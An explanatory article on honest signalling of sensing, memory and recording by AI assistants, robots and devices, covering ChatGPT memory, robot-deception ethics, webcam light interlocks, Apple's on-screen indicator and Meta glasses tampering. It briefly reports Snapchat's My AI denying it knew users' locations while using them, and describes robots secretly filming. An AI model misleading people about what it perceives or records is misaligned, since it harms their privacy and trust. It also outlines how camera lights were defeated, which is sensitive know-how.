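# How AI systems can honestly signal what they perceive, remember and record

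## What it means for an AI system to signal honestly what it senses, remembers and records

An AI system signals honestly when the lights, notices and statements that describe its sensing, memory and storage match what it is doing. The subject covers chat assistants that accept photographs and files, glasses and pendants with cameras and microphones, and robots that work in homes and shops. These systems take in information about people, keep some of it for later use, and leave copies on a device or a company's servers. Hardly any of this is visible from outside. A lens, for example, looks the same whether or not its camera is running. People therefore depend on signals, meaning anything that indicates the system's state, such as a lamp, a shutter sound, an icon, a page of stored notes or an assistant's statement about itself. A signal can be wrong because a company wants to hide something,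 but also because a wire has come loose or a language model's statement was a guess.

### Perceiving, remembering and recording

Perceiving, or sensing, means receiving input now, through a camera, microphone, location service, screen capture or attached file. Remembering means holding earlier information that the assistant can still use in its answers. Recording, or logging, means keeping a copy anywhere, whether or not the assistant can use it. The provider is the company that runs the model or device and controls its storage. Much of the recording happens on the provider's side, where the assistant cannot access it.

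A language model's perception and short-term memory both depend on its context window, which is all the text, images and sound it can draw on while producing an answer. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for its Claude models, compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger training data. The user supplies only part of the window's contents. Software usually puts a system prompt at the start, a set of instructions and facts that the user generally doesn't see. Software also adds memories from earlier conversations. In an example from Anthropic's tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a user states a preference on a Tuesday and Claude writes a note about it. On Thursday, the software inserts that note into a new conversation before the user's first message, so the model itself need not have changed for the preference to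 carry over.

Suppose a woman photographs the label on her medicine and shows the picture to OpenAI's ChatGPT to ask about the dose. In an ordinary chat with memory switched on, the model perceives the picture and may save a note that she takes the drug, and the chat stays in her account. If the case were slightly different, some of these things could happen without the others.

If she opens a temporary chat instead, the model still perceives the label, but the chat adds nothing to what ChatGPT remembers about her. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that such a chat creates no memories, while OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. So OpenAI has recorded the picture and the assistant will not ordinarily remember it. (OpenAI reserves an exception for limited safety uses of earlier conversations.)

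Or she uses an ordinary chat and deletes it afterwards. A saved memory is a short note about a user that the assistant reads in later conversations. It is stored separately from the chat it came from and, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, can remain after that chat is deleted. The assistant can then remember the medicine after the picture has gone from the chat history. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* adds that the company schedules a deleted chat for permanent removal within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties, but that a file saved separately stays until the user deletes it too. The note is itself a small record, so remembering across conversations always involves some recording, even when the picture isn't kept.

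A system can record something without perceiving it. If a user pastes a photograph into a PDF and stores that file in a ChatGPT project, the model may never receive the image, because embedded images in project files "may not be included automatically", according to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*. Likewise, a user can attach a sound recording to a chat whose model cannot transcribe it.

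A system can also perceive content without keeping it. Apple says its Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers for requests too demanding for the user's own device, processes data only to fulfil the request and retains none of it afterwards. Apple does collect the approximate size of each request and response, the features used and the time taken, so saying that it records nothing would be an overstatement.

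### Who a signal is for

The user can open settings, read notices and ask the assistant questions. A bystander, someone sensed by a device that another person owns or uses, has much less information. A stranger facing camera glasses sees the frame and perhaps a light, but has no memory page to check. An auditor is an outside tester, researcher or regulator who wants to know how often the signals are right and may have logs or source code to compare them with.

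Signals reach these people through hardware, the interface or the model's own words. Hardware is suited to showing what is happening now. A lamp can show that a camera is on, but it can hardly show that a server will keep the footage for a month. An interface can show more, but it may still be incomplete. OpenAI cautions that ChatGPT's memory summary is a high-level view that may leave out details and sources the assistant can use. The model can describe any state in words, but its description may be false.

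### False denials and false claims

Any yes-or-no signal can match the real state in two ways and miss it in two ways.

| | The system is doing it | The system is not doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal indicates "yes" | Accurate | False claim |
| Signal indicates "no" | False denial | Accurate |

"It" stands for sensing, remembering or recording, and each needs its own table. For example, an assistant can correctly say that it will not remember a photograph but wrongly say that no copy exists. The absence of a signal can also belong in the bottom row, because once people know that a device has a recording lamp, they take a dark lamp to mean that the camera is off.

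The rate of each error is a conditional probability:

- False denial rate, *d* = P(signal indicates "no" | the system is doing it)
- False claim rate, *c* = P(signal indicates "yes" | the system is not doing it)

The false denial rate is measured only over the time a system is sensing, remembering or recording, and the false claim rate only over the time it is not. An error rate over all occasions can hide a bad signal. If a camera runs for 10 minutes in every 1,000 and its lamp stays dark for 2 of those 10, only 0.2% of all minutes contain a false denial, but the false denial rate is 20%. Both rates are necessary because a lamp that never goes out has a false denial rate of zero and a false claim rate of one, and gives no information about whether the camera is running.

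A person looking at a dark lamp wants to know the chance that the camera is on. If the camera runs for a fraction *p* of the time, Bayes' rule gives this chance as *dp* / (*dp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)), where *d* is the chance that the lamp is dark when the camera is on and *c* is the chance that it is lit when the camera is off. With *d* at 20% and *c* at 10%, the result is about 0.2% when the camera runs 1% of the time and about 18% when it runs half the time. The lamp is equally faulty in both cases, but how far a bystander can trust it depends on how often the camera runs, which bystanders seldom know.

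When a system falsely denies sensing, remembering or recording something, it usually harms privacy, because people who believe that nothing is watching or keeping a copy will say, show and upload things they would otherwise hold back. Snapchat's chatbot My AI, for example, denied knowing users' locations and then gave answers that drew on them. False claims to sense, remember or record usually hurt people who rely on the system. Someone who believes that an assistant has stored her allergy may not mention it again, and a shopkeeper who wrongly believes that a camera is recording has no footage after a burglary. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk and colleagues, 2025), a paper on consent and social robots, describes how people who overestimate a robot's abilities trust it too much and decide badly as a result. False claims can also harm people who don't rely on the system, as when a dummy camera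 frightens them out of speaking freely.

### Danaher's three kinds of robotic deception

*Robot Betrayal*, Danaher's philosophical guide to the ethics of deceptive robots, sets three conditions for a wrong signal to count as deception. The robot uses a signal in speech, behaviour or appearance; the use violates the expectations people attach to such a signal; and this serves an ulterior purpose, which may be the robot's own or that of a third party such as its maker.

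Danaher sorts robot deception into three types by its subject. External state deception concerns the world outside the robot, as when a diagnostic robot misleads a patient about her health to tempt her into unnecessary treatment. In superficial state deception, the robot suggests a capacity or inner state that it lacks. For example, it appears to look at someone but cannot see. Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or state that the robot has. Danaher's example is a robot that turns its eyes away from a person while a concealed camera keeps filming.

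Hidden state deception roughly corresponds to false denial, and superficial state deception to false claim. Storage fits less well, because a copy in a provider's data centre is not a capacity of the robot, and whether it counts as an internal state or a fact about the outside world is debatable.

Danaher argues that superficial state deception is, in most cases, not deception at all. Under his "ethical behaviourism", outward behaviour is the best evidence anyone has, for ethical purposes, of another being's inner states, so a robot that consistently and completely behaves as if it cares gives people adequate grounds to treat the care as genuine. This argument relies on the fact that nobody can observe another's mind directly, so it offers little defence of a false claim about a camera or memory store, which an engineer can inspect. Danaher grants that painted-on eyes should convince nobody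 that a robot can see, and recommends checking, for example, whether it can describe what a person is wearing.

Danaher takes hidden state deception far more seriously, as a form of betrayal. He borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as a market exchange under contract, and thick ones, such as friendship and family, which rest on shared history, meaning and belonging. Thick relations carry duties of loyalty. Betrayal gives a person good reason to re-evaluate such a relation, and the betrayer has typically been serving a third party's interests. Companies market some robots as companions and carers, and people who live with these robots build up a shared history with them. Danaher concludes that if such a robot secretly gathers information for somebody else, the wrong is worse than ordinary corporate snooping, and an appeal to some greater good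 does not easily excuse it.

One objection is that nobody can have a thick relation with a machine, and Margalit at one point suggests that such relations are uniquely human. Danaher again answers with ethical behaviourism, and admits the irony that his case against hidden state deception works only for those who accept that a robot's outward friendliness is not already a fraud. Another objection is based on experiments in which people held robots to a more utilitarian standard than humans. Danaher points out that those experiments involved trolley-style dilemmas, not close companions, and measured what people expect of robots, which does not settle what people ought to demand.

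A more serious limit concerns bystanders. Danaher places the thick relation between the robot and its end user, and he allows that loyalty to the user may sometimes call for deceiving outsiders. A companion robot that secretly films a visitor for its owner would betray nobody in his sense. The filming would have to be wrong for some other reason, such as the visitor's privacy.

Danaher's theory is also less convincing when nobody is hiding anything. Suppose a software update breaks the link between a microphone and its indicator light, so the light stays dark while the microphone runs. People form a false belief and the light violates their expectations, but by Danaher's definition this is not deception because it serves no ulterior end. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, reach the opposite verdict because they start from the person deceived.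 They note that some people with dementia take dolls made as children's toys for real babies, although no one set out to create that false belief. On their view, the wrongness of a deception depends on its harmful effects, whatever the maker intended.

The two positions are useful for different purposes. Intention matters for blame, and it can change. For example, a manufacturer that learns the indicator is broken and leaves it that way to save money has acquired an ulterior end. The person in front of the microphone is equally exposed whether or not anyone intended to deceive them. False denials and false claims, as defined above, depend only on whether the signal matches the system's state, so an auditor can count them without determining anyone's intent.

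### How people judge a robot that films in secret

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, used Danaher's categories to study how 498 people recruited online judged robot deception. Each participant read one of three short stories. In the medical story, a care robot tells a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease that her husband will be home soon, although he died about three years earlier. In the cleaning story, a housekeeping robot that appears to do nothing but clean records video while a guest is in a house rented through a home-sharing app, in an area with recent robberies. In the retail story, a robot that cannot feel anything complains of soreness while helping to carry a couch, and a colleague has another worker take its place. Participants rated their approval from −100 to +100 and the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100,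 and said whether the behaviour was deceptive.

| Story | Kind of deception | Mean approval | Mean deceptiveness | Answered "yes, deceptive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | External state | 22.7 | 62.4 | 93 of 169 |
| Cleaning | Hidden state | −74.6 | 78.3 | 117 of 161 |
| Retail | Superficial state | −39.3 | 60.4 | 92 of 166 |

The cleaning robot that secretly filmed scored worst on every measure. When asked how they would justify this, 23 participants mentioned robberies or safety and 15 mentioned checking the quality of the cleaning, but 58 said that nothing justified it. In the cleaning story, 111 participants also named the property's owner or manager as deceptive, and 16 named the robot's programmer or creator, whereas roughly three-quarters of those who read the other stories blamed only the robot.

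Participants shared Danaher's view that hidden state deception is the worst kind. They disagreed with him about superficial state deception, which he mostly declines to call deception at all. More than half of those who read the retail story called the robot deceptive, and on average they disapproved of it, whereas readers of the medical story on average approved of the lie to Maria. The results also give limited support to his explanation of why hidden state deception is so bad. Rosero and colleagues suggest that participants may have felt the filming as a betrayal, but participants condemned it even though Alex had only just arrived and had almost no relationship with the robot. Most also counted the robot's silence about the camera as deceptive, although it only cleaned and never explicitly denied filming.

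It is hard to say how much of the disapproval comes from the concealment. Each kind of deception appeared in only one story, and the stories differ in many other ways. For example, the medical robot spares someone pain, while the cleaning robot films a guest in private quarters. No group read about a robot that filmed Alex openly, so the −74.6 combines dislike of the filming itself with dislike of hiding it.

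### Grounds for believing a signal

Biologists and economists have long asked why anyone should believe a signal from a sender who could gain by lying. Their answers apply fairly well to machines.

Sometimes a signal physically cannot differ from the state it reports. *Formants provide honest acoustic cues to body size in American alligators*, a study of animal calls, mentions a funnel-web building spider whose body weight determines the vibrations of its web, so a rival can judge its opponent reliably. The closest equivalent in a device is a lamp on the same circuit as the camera sensor, which lights whenever the sensor has power. The lamp is a strong guarantee about power to the sensor, but it doesn't show what happens to the picture.

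In other cases lying is possible but does the liar more harm than good. An older idea in biology, the handicap principle, held that honest signals must burden the signaller, as a peacock's tail does. More recent models reject this. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) shows that signals that take little effort to produce can stay honest if faking them would do the signaller enough harm. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) proves that an honest signal can have any cost at equilibrium, even a negative one. A truthful privacy notice therefore need not burden the provider, as long as the expected penalty for a false one is large enough. Suppose a false notice gains the provider *g*, and discovery, which has probability *π*, would lose it *L* in fines and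 customers. Lying is then unprofitable only when *πL* exceeds *g*. Secret logs on a company's own servers make *π* small, so even a large fine may deter very little.

Raising *π* means letting outsiders check claims. Apple lets independent researchers inspect the code that runs on its Private Cloud Compute servers, and a user's device verifies the identity and configuration of those servers before it sends a request. Economists contrast checkable claims with cheap talk, which takes no resources to send, binds nobody and gives outsiders nothing to verify. Where checking is easy, customers can also learn from a firm's silence. The firm with the best practices has a reason to prove them. Customers then think less of the firms that stay quiet, which gives the best of those firms a reason to prove its practices too, and so on. This works only if the audience notices the silence, and a bystander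 who does not know that a pair of glasses contains a camera will not notice that its maker has proved nothing about it.

Checkable claims can also mislead by what they leave out. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a furnace salesman who displays a chart of one model's projected lifetime cost. Every figure may be right, but the buyer still has to wonder about the charts the salesman didn't show. Similarly, "We do not store your photos" can be accurate but omit the notes that an assistant made from them.

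When an AI assistant says "I am not recording," no circuit connects those words to a microphone, the model faces no penalty if they are false, and the listener cannot inspect the server from inside the conversation. An assistant's statements about itself are credible only to the extent that the software around the model gives it accurate facts and someone outside can check the statements against those facts.

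## How indicator lights are tied to cameras and microphones

An indicator light is separate from its camera or microphone, so the manufacturer has to link the two. The link may be a short strip of copper, a program inside the camera, or a long chain of software that displays a green dot on a screen. Anyone who relies on the indicator is trusting every part of that link, because a fault in any part can leave the indicator off while the camera or microphone is on.

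| Design | What has to work as promised | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
| Light on the sensor's power line | The wiring and the lamp | The lamp burns out and the camera runs without it |
| Light that the camera's firmware switches | The lamp and the firmware | A bug or altered firmware keeps the lamp dark |
| Dot that the operating system draws | The whole operating system and the screen | Malware in control of the system removes or covers the dot |
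| Dot that an isolated part of the processor draws | The isolated software, the chip and the screen | A flaw in the isolated part removes the dot, or a green background hides it |
| Shutter or power switch | The shutter or switch, and the user's memory | The user forgets to close it |

A switch that physically cuts the power, or a shutter, gives the strongest protection against malicious software. Next comes a light on the power line, then an on-screen dot drawn by an isolated part of the processor, then one drawn by an ordinary operating system. A light controlled by firmware has no fixed place in this ranking, because how well it protects depends on who can change the firmware. Any ordinary program could change it on some older MacBooks, so their light was probably easier to defeat than an on-screen dot would have been.

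### A light on the sensor's power line

When the indicator light shares the sensor's circuit, a controller chip turns both on at once, and no program can run the sensor with the light off. *iSeeYou* (Brocker and Checkoway, 2014), a study of older MacBook cameras, recommends this arrangement and describes two alternatives.

The lamp can share the sensor's reset line instead. While the controller holds the sensor in reset, the sensor produces no images and the lamp stays off. When the controller releases the sensor, the lamp lights. This design adds a slight delay, because a reset erases the sensor's settings and the controller has to send them again. Alternatively, a small circuit can monitor the sensor's output and keep the lamp lit as long as image signals keep arriving. This ties the lamp to the images, but software can often change what the output signals mean.

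Apple states on its support page *Don't close your MacBook, MacBook Air or MacBook Pro with a cover* that the camera cannot run unless its green light comes on. According to 9to5Mac's security column *Security Bite* (2026), Apple has kept the sensor and the light on one circuit since late 2008, and no known malware gets around it. An independent examination of the circuit would be better evidence than an absence of known malware. In July 2013, Brocker and Checkoway told Apple that they had disabled the webcam light on an older model, though they did not test the later cameras. That same month, members of a hacking forum were assuring one another that nobody could disable a webcam's light because it was part of the hardware.

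Even a perfectly wired lamp can fail. The camera still works, but nobody looking at it can tell whether it is in use. A commenter on the Schneier on Security blog post *Apple's Camera Indicator Lights* (2026) proposed powering the lamp first and letting current reach the camera only after a small detector has measured the lamp's light. A failed lamp would then disable the camera. The commenter conceded that this is uncomfortably close to planned obsolescence, since the failure of one cheap part could make an otherwise good camera unusable.

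A light wired to the sensor's power line also stays on only as long as the sensor does. At the start of the 2008 school year, the Lower Merion School District in Pennsylvania gave its students MacBooks with remote administration software, and over the next 18 months officials captured more than 30,000 webcam images. The green light came on briefly for each picture. Brocker and Checkoway point out that the light worked as intended, and some teachers became worried enough to cover their own lenses. A timer that kept the light on for several seconds would have made each picture easier to spot, though people may not notice or understand such lights.

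Brocker and Checkoway observed that standalone USB microphones commonly have an indicator light but laptop microphones generally do not. Even a laptop with an excellent camera light may therefore give no hardware signal when its microphone is on.

### iSeeYou and the limits of a "hardware interlock"

In the loosest arrangement, a device's firmware, the software that runs on a chip inside it, turns the sensor on with one command and the light on with another. The Logitech QuickCam Pro 9000 webcam came with a setting that turned its light off. Brocker and Checkoway call such settings a very bad idea, because malware can use any control that the user can.

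Apple built its iSight camera into the iMac G5 and into early Intel iMacs, MacBooks and MacBook Pros until roughly 2008. According to AppleInsider's *Researchers find way to activate iSight cameras without alerting users*, the design included a "hardware interlock", a physical connection between the sensor and the light that was intended to stop the camera from running with the light off.

The interlock used a single wire. One output of the camera's controller chip went both to the lamp and to the sensor's standby input, which stops the sensor from sending pictures. The firmware could either put the sensor on standby with the lamp off or let it send pictures with the lamp on. In theory, then, even faulty firmware could not keep the lamp off while the sensor was sending pictures.

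The lamp followed the standby signal, but the sensor was a general-purpose part with many settings, some of which made it ignore that signal. Software could change those settings so that the lamp indicated standby while the sensor kept filming. A lamp on the sensor's power line would have avoided this flaw, because no setting lets a sensor run without power.

An attacker could change the settings by replacing the controller's firmware. The controller kept no permanent copy of its firmware and received one from the computer each time it powered up. Any ordinary program could send it a replacement at any time after that, without an administrator's password. Brocker and Checkoway wrote replacement firmware and a demonstration app, also called iSeeYou, that recorded video with the light off. 9to5Mac's explanation that Apple had linked the old sensor and light "with software" is slightly inaccurate,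 because they were linked by a wire whose effect software could override.

The flaw was hard to fix in cameras already in use. New firmware could not prevent its own replacement, because the chip handled replacement requests at a level the firmware could not block. Apple's App Sandbox, which limits what an app can reach, applied only to apps that opted in, and people who write malware have no reason to opt in. The researchers wrote an addition to the operating system, iSightDefender, that blocked ordinary programs from replacing the firmware. It could not stop malware with root privileges, meaning full administrative control of the computer, and only different hardware could have done that. Apple employees followed up several times after the July 2013 report but did not tell the researchers of any plan to fix the problem.

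For later cameras, Brocker and Checkoway recommended storing the firmware permanently inside the camera, choosing a controller that can refuse replacements, and accepting only updates with a valid cryptographic signature, which shows they come from the manufacturer. They also considered whether anyone has a good reason to film with the light off. The best reason they found was to recover stolen laptops, because the light would warn the thief. That example is awkward because Lower Merion's officials had used a theft-tracking feature to photograph students.

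### Dots on a screen

iPhones have no camera lamp, and show a green dot on the display instead. In the ordinary version of this design, an app asks the operating system for the camera, and the system starts the sensor and draws the dot as two separate actions. The user has to trust the whole operating system, above all its kernel, the central program that controls the hardware. Malware that takes over the kernel could start the camera and leave out the dot, or draw something else on top of it. A software fault could have the same effect without any attacker, and a dot on a dead or switched-off screen is no use to anybody.

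Add-on tools have the same dependence. OverSight, a free program by the security researcher Patrick Wardle, alerts Mac users whenever the webcam becomes active. 9to5Mac recommends it partly because some Mac malware waits until the user has walked away before trying to use the camera. An indicator light is little help to someone in another room, but an alert may still be on the screen when they return.

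Apple has since moved the drawing of the dot outside the kernel's control. iMore's *This secret M4 iPad security feature* reported that the M4 iPad Pro was the first device with what Apple calls a Secure Indicator Light. In March 2026 the same kind of indicator drew wide attention on the MacBook Neo, a laptop with no separate camera lamp. Apple's *Mac on-screen camera indicator light*, a note in its security guide, says the design should prevent any "untrusted software", even with root or kernel privileges, from using the camera without visibly lighting the dot. The dot sits in the top right corner of the display. A screenshot in Daring Fireball's *Apple’s Platform Security Guide Adds a Brief Note* (2026) shows that it stays there when an app fills the screen.

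Apple's two-sentence note doesn't explain how this works. The developer Guilherme Rambo explained some of it in a message published in Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo’s On-Screen Camera* (2026). The code for the dot runs in an exclave, a part of the system with its own small operating system, separate from the kernel. The kernel can communicate with it only through a very limited set of requests. The exclave draws the dot directly on the screen hardware, so an attacker who controls the kernel still cannot turn on the camera without the dot appearing. Rambo judged this "almost as secure" as a hardware light. Daring Fireball's reviewer had assumed that a hardware light was significantly safer, but withdrew the assumption after reading Apple's note and Rambo's message.

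### Can a drawn dot match a wired light?

The security specialist Bruce Schneier called Apple's system "really well-designed" on his blog, Schneier on Security, but many of his readers disagreed. One asked what would stop malware from painting over the dot immediately after the exclave had drawn it. Apple promises that the dot will be visible, not just that the exclave will try to draw it, so if its description is accurate, something does prevent this. But Apple has not published how the display combines the dot with the rest of the screen, so outsiders have to trust Apple or test the system themselves.

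A harder objection is that a full-screen game could camouflage the dot by filling the top right corner with the same green, and use the camera only at those moments. The user would not see the dot even though the exclave was working correctly. The reader who raised this called it a problem of in-band signalling, because the warning appears on the screen, which the attacker can also write to. A lamp in the frame around the screen avoids the problem, since no app can change the frame's colour. Apple could protect the dot by keeping a contrasting border around it, but does not mention one in its note.

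Other readers objected that the exclave is more complex than a shared power line, which has hardly any parts to attack. The exclave is a second operating system, and its code, like all code, has bugs. One reader added that malware might get in below the exclave, through the firmware that starts the computer. The same reader worried that a government could in principle order Apple to ship an update that leaves out the dot, since Apple's promise covers only untrusted software and Apple decides which software to trust. An update could not change the wiring of a shared power line in a laptop that somebody already owns.

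Vesselin Bontchev pointed out in the comments, however, that Apple's approach also works for the microphone, which normally has no hardware light, and Rambo made the same point. Another commenter, whose son had worked on the system at Apple, said it also checks that a physical screen is connected, so malware cannot run the camera when there is nowhere to show the dot.

Rambo's "almost" seems about right. For a camera, a light on the power line is still the better guarantee, because it requires less trust and software on the computer can't camouflage it. For a microphone, a well-protected dot is clearly better than the usual alternative, which is no hardware signal at all.

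### Shutters, switches and a cover that closes itself

Unlike a light, a shutter blocks the camera's view. A closed shutter also shows that the view is blocked, whatever the software is doing, though an open one doesn't show whether the camera is running. One of Schneier's readers described a Lenovo laptop with a sliding shutter that shows red over the lens when closed. If the shutter breaks, the owner can see the damage, which is rarely true of a light.

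A power switch can also protect a microphone if it actually breaks the circuit. The Framework Laptop 16 has separate switches for its camera and microphone above the screen. One user's laptop had a slide switch that the maker described as a hardware control for Wi-Fi, but after installing Linux, the user could turn Wi-Fi on and off whatever the switch's position. The switch had evidently only sent a request to software. A camera switch built the same way would give no stronger a guarantee than an operating system's indicator dot, though it would look far more convincing.

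Apple advises against most camera covers. Its laptops close so tightly that anything thicker than 0.1 mm over the camera may damage the display, and a cover can also interfere with the light sensor that adjusts the screen. 9to5Mac concludes that covers do more harm to the hardware than good for privacy. That is reasonable if the worry is secret filming and the Mac's light is properly wired, but a cover can still protect against mistakes. One 9to5Mac reader keeps a cover on in case the camera is already running when a video call begins. The green light would accurately show that the camera was on, but it would come on too late to keep the reader from being seen.

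Covers don't help when people forget to close them. *Smart Webcam Cover*, a 2021 study by Do, Park and colleagues, surveyed 200 people in the United States who used some kind of cover, and 61.5% could recall a specific recent occasion when they had left the camera uncovered but would have wanted it closed. Because this figure counts people rather than occasions, it doesn't show how often a typical user forgets, but it does suggest that forgetting is a normal part of using a cover. Some of the 15 people the team interviewed had been frightened or embarrassed when they noticed the camera was uncovered, while others had simply gone to another room to get dressed.

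The team's remedy was a thin film over the lens that turns clear only when it receives a voltage. A light detector sat over the camera's own indicator. In the first version, the film cleared when the indicator came on and turned opaque when it went off. The film would therefore block the camera's view if malware suppressed the light while filming, or if the battery ran out. Engineers call such a design fail-safe because its most likely failures leave it in the harmless state. A motorised version with a sliding cover was not fail-safe, because the cover would stay wherever it was when the battery ran out.

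The first version had a serious gap. An attacker who didn't mind the light coming on could start the camera in the normal way, and the film would clear. Do and colleagues therefore changed the design so that the user has to press a button to uncover the lens, while covering stays automatic. The lens is now uncovered only if the camera's light is on and a person has recently chosen to use it. The design can still fail, for example if the detector registers light when the indicator is off, though careful fitting should mostly prevent this. The cover also doesn't protect against someone who hijacks a video call already in progress.

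Twenty users of webcam covers evaluated the designs and rated the improved version as more protective than manual covers. The battery lasts about a day, and participants only watched videos of the device, so the study cannot show whether they would have kept it charged. The prototype was also more than 1.5 mm thick, far above Apple's limit, so under Apple's guidance a MacBook owner would have to remove it before closing the lid and remember to put it back.

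### Meta's glasses and the timing of a check

The likely attacker on a laptop is far away and works through software, but on camera glasses it may be the wearer, who can cover the light with a finger or tape. Even the best wiring can't prevent this, so the glasses have to check whether the light is blocked.

Meta's glasses have a white light on the front that blinks while the wearer captures photos or video for their gallery. According to Meta (2026), the light has no off switch, and from the second generation onwards the camera will not work if the glasses detect that something is blocking the light. An error in this check could either stop the wearer from taking a photo when the light is clear or let them record bystanders without warning when it is blocked.

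Wearers soon found ways around the indicator light check on Meta's smart glasses. In October 2025, 404 Media reported on a hobbyist who disabled the light for a small fee and left the glasses otherwise intact. Road to VR's *Meta Closes Smart Glasses Privacy Loophole With New Camera-Killing Update* explains that the check could detect tape over the light but not a destroyed light. In July 2026, Meta released a mandatory update that also disables the camera when the light has been destroyed.

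Android Authority's *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (2026) described how the glasses still made the check only when a recording began, so a wearer could start filming with the light in full view and then cover it. Android Authority compared this to an old trick with the first PlayStation, which checked a game disc only at start-up, so players could swap in a copied disc afterwards. The old MacBook camera had a similar weakness because it started with Apple's firmware but accepted a replacement later. Software that checks a condition only once goes on acting as if the condition still holds, even after it has changed.

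On August 27, 2026, Alex Himel, Meta's head of wearables, announced a further update. The camera now stops if someone covers the light during a recording, according to 9to5Google's *Meta Ray-Ban update will block the most obvious loophole*. *Meta Moved Its Capture LED Check From the Start of a Recording* (Kuo, 2026) describes this as turning a precondition into an invariant, a condition that must hold for the entire recording.

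Suppose a wearer covers the light *t* seconds into a recording that lasts *T* seconds. Under the old rule, which checked the light only at the start, the camera films for *T* − *t* seconds without a visible light. With a reliable check every *τ* seconds, it does so for at most about *τ* seconds. If the light is covered 5 seconds into a 10-minute video, the old rule allows 595 seconds of hidden filming, while a check every second allows at most about one. Shorter intervals protect bystanders better but use more of a small battery. Kuo notes that Meta has published neither the interval nor the detection method, so nobody outside the company can calculate the real figure.

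Frequent checks also don't help if the sensor misses a covered light each time. In July, after the update for damaged lights, a reporter tried cheap stickers that hide the light from people but do not trigger the sensor. Engadget's *A $2 sticker let me bypass the Meta Glasses' anti-creep feature* describes the reporter wearing second-generation glasses outdoors with the light undetectable and no warning from the device. Meta replied that it was exploring ways to strengthen its detection. The August change altered when the glasses check the light, but Meta has published nothing showing that it also fixed the sticker problem.

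The stickers also cast doubt on Meta's estimate of how common tampering is. In *Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses* (Capelouto, 2026), Himel said that people had tampered with fewer than one in a thousand of all glasses sold. Meta sold 7 million pairs in 2025 alone, and one in a thousand of those would be 7,000. If the estimate rests on tampering that the glasses detect, it leaves out wearers whose stickers go undetected. Himel called the contest "a little bit of a cat and mouse game" and did not expect it to end.

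Kuo argues that Meta's checks are weak because they run on a device in the wearer's possession, and contrasts them with an Apple patent application published in August 2026. Apple describes a protected audio processor that plays a sound when recording starts, and a separate protected microphone that confirms the sound came out. This would test the signal after it has left the device, which a wired lamp cannot do. But this is a patent application, not a product, and a microphone on the device can confirm only that the sound was audible there, not that a stranger across the street heard it.

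## Whether people notice and understand indicators

An indicator light can work perfectly and still inform nobody, because people learn from it only if they see it and know what it means. The chance that an indicator informs someone while a sensor is running is the product of three probabilities:

P(informed) = *r* × *n* × *u*

- *r* (reliability) is the chance that the indicator is on when the sensor is on, which equals one minus the false denial rate.
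- *n* (noticing) is the chance that the person notices the indicator when it is on.
- *u* (understanding) is the chance that a person who notices it knows what it means.

One low value keeps the whole product low. The formula covers only what people learn from the indicator itself. It leaves out other cues that the camera is on, such as seeing your own face in a video window.

Portnoff, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Somebody's Watching Me?*, found that 44.9% of people working at a laptop noticed its webcam light come on. Of those, 54.5% also reported that the webcam was recording. At these rates, a light that always works would inform about 24.5% of people (0.449 × 0.545). A light that fails one time in five would inform about 19.6%, so repairing it completely would inform only about five more people in every hundred.

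### The webcam light experiments

Portnoff's team told 98 participants that the study was about how people perform tasks on a computer, and seated them at laptops with a blue light next to the webcam lens. Each person spent 10 to 15 minutes reading a passage, writing an essay, playing the puzzle game 2048 or watching a talk. At a random moment after the first five minutes, the webcam recorded for 10 seconds with its light on. Participants then took a short test on paper, on the desk in front of the laptop, and the webcam recorded them for another 10 seconds.

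| Measure of noticing | Computer task | Paper task |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the light or webcam when asked if anything unexpected had happened | 27.6% | 0% |
| Picked the light from a list of possible events | 44.9% | 5.1% |
| Looked at the camera in the webcam's recording | 48.9% | 4.3% |

The recordings support the answers that people picked from the list. They also show that all 46 people who looked at the camera during the computer task did so within four seconds, 33 of them immediately. People seem to respond to the light coming on, so if they miss it at first, they may not notice it for some time. The type of computer task made no significant difference, though each group had fewer than 30 people.

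The paper task is closer to the situations in which secret filming does the most harm, when someone is near an open laptop but not using it. In a separate survey of 492 webcam owners, Portnoff and colleagues found that 41% were comfortable changing clothes in front of an open laptop. Nineteen respondents had seen their webcam light come on when they weren't using the camera. Eighteen attributed it to normal behaviour or human error, and the other had ransomware.

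For a follow-up experiment, the team designed a much more conspicuous signal. A translucent red camera symbol filled the screen and blinked three times, then shrank into the upper right corner and kept blinking there for seven seconds. Of 81 new participants, 37 had only the blue light and 44 had both the light and the symbol.

| | Light only | Light and red symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed it, computer task | 40.5% | 93.2% |
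| Reported that the webcam was recording, computer task | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| Noticed it, paper task | 5.4% | 59.1% |
| Reported that the webcam was recording, paper task | 5.4% | 18.2% |

At the computer, more than twice as many people noticed the symbol as noticed the light, but no more people realised that the webcam was recording. At most 11 of the 41 who noticed the symbol understood it, and some remembered only red arrows or blocks. Portnoff and colleagues concluded that about as many people understood the symbol as understood the light, because neither difference in the recording rows was statistically significant. With groups this small, a real difference could easily go undetected. Some participants may also have ticked only one event on the list when they could have ticked several, which would make understanding look worse than it was.

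The symbol was larger, redder and more animated than the light, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. In a pilot, slow blinking alone did not significantly improve the ordinary light. Software drew the symbol, so the researchers wanted a hardware version for a real product.

### Dots on phones

Since version 12, Android has shown a coloured dot at the top of the screen when an app uses the camera or microphone. Guerra, Scalabrino and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Privacy Indicators*, tested this indicator with 122 Android users. All of them read Google's description of the dot and tried a demonstration before using simulated versions of four popular apps on their own phones.

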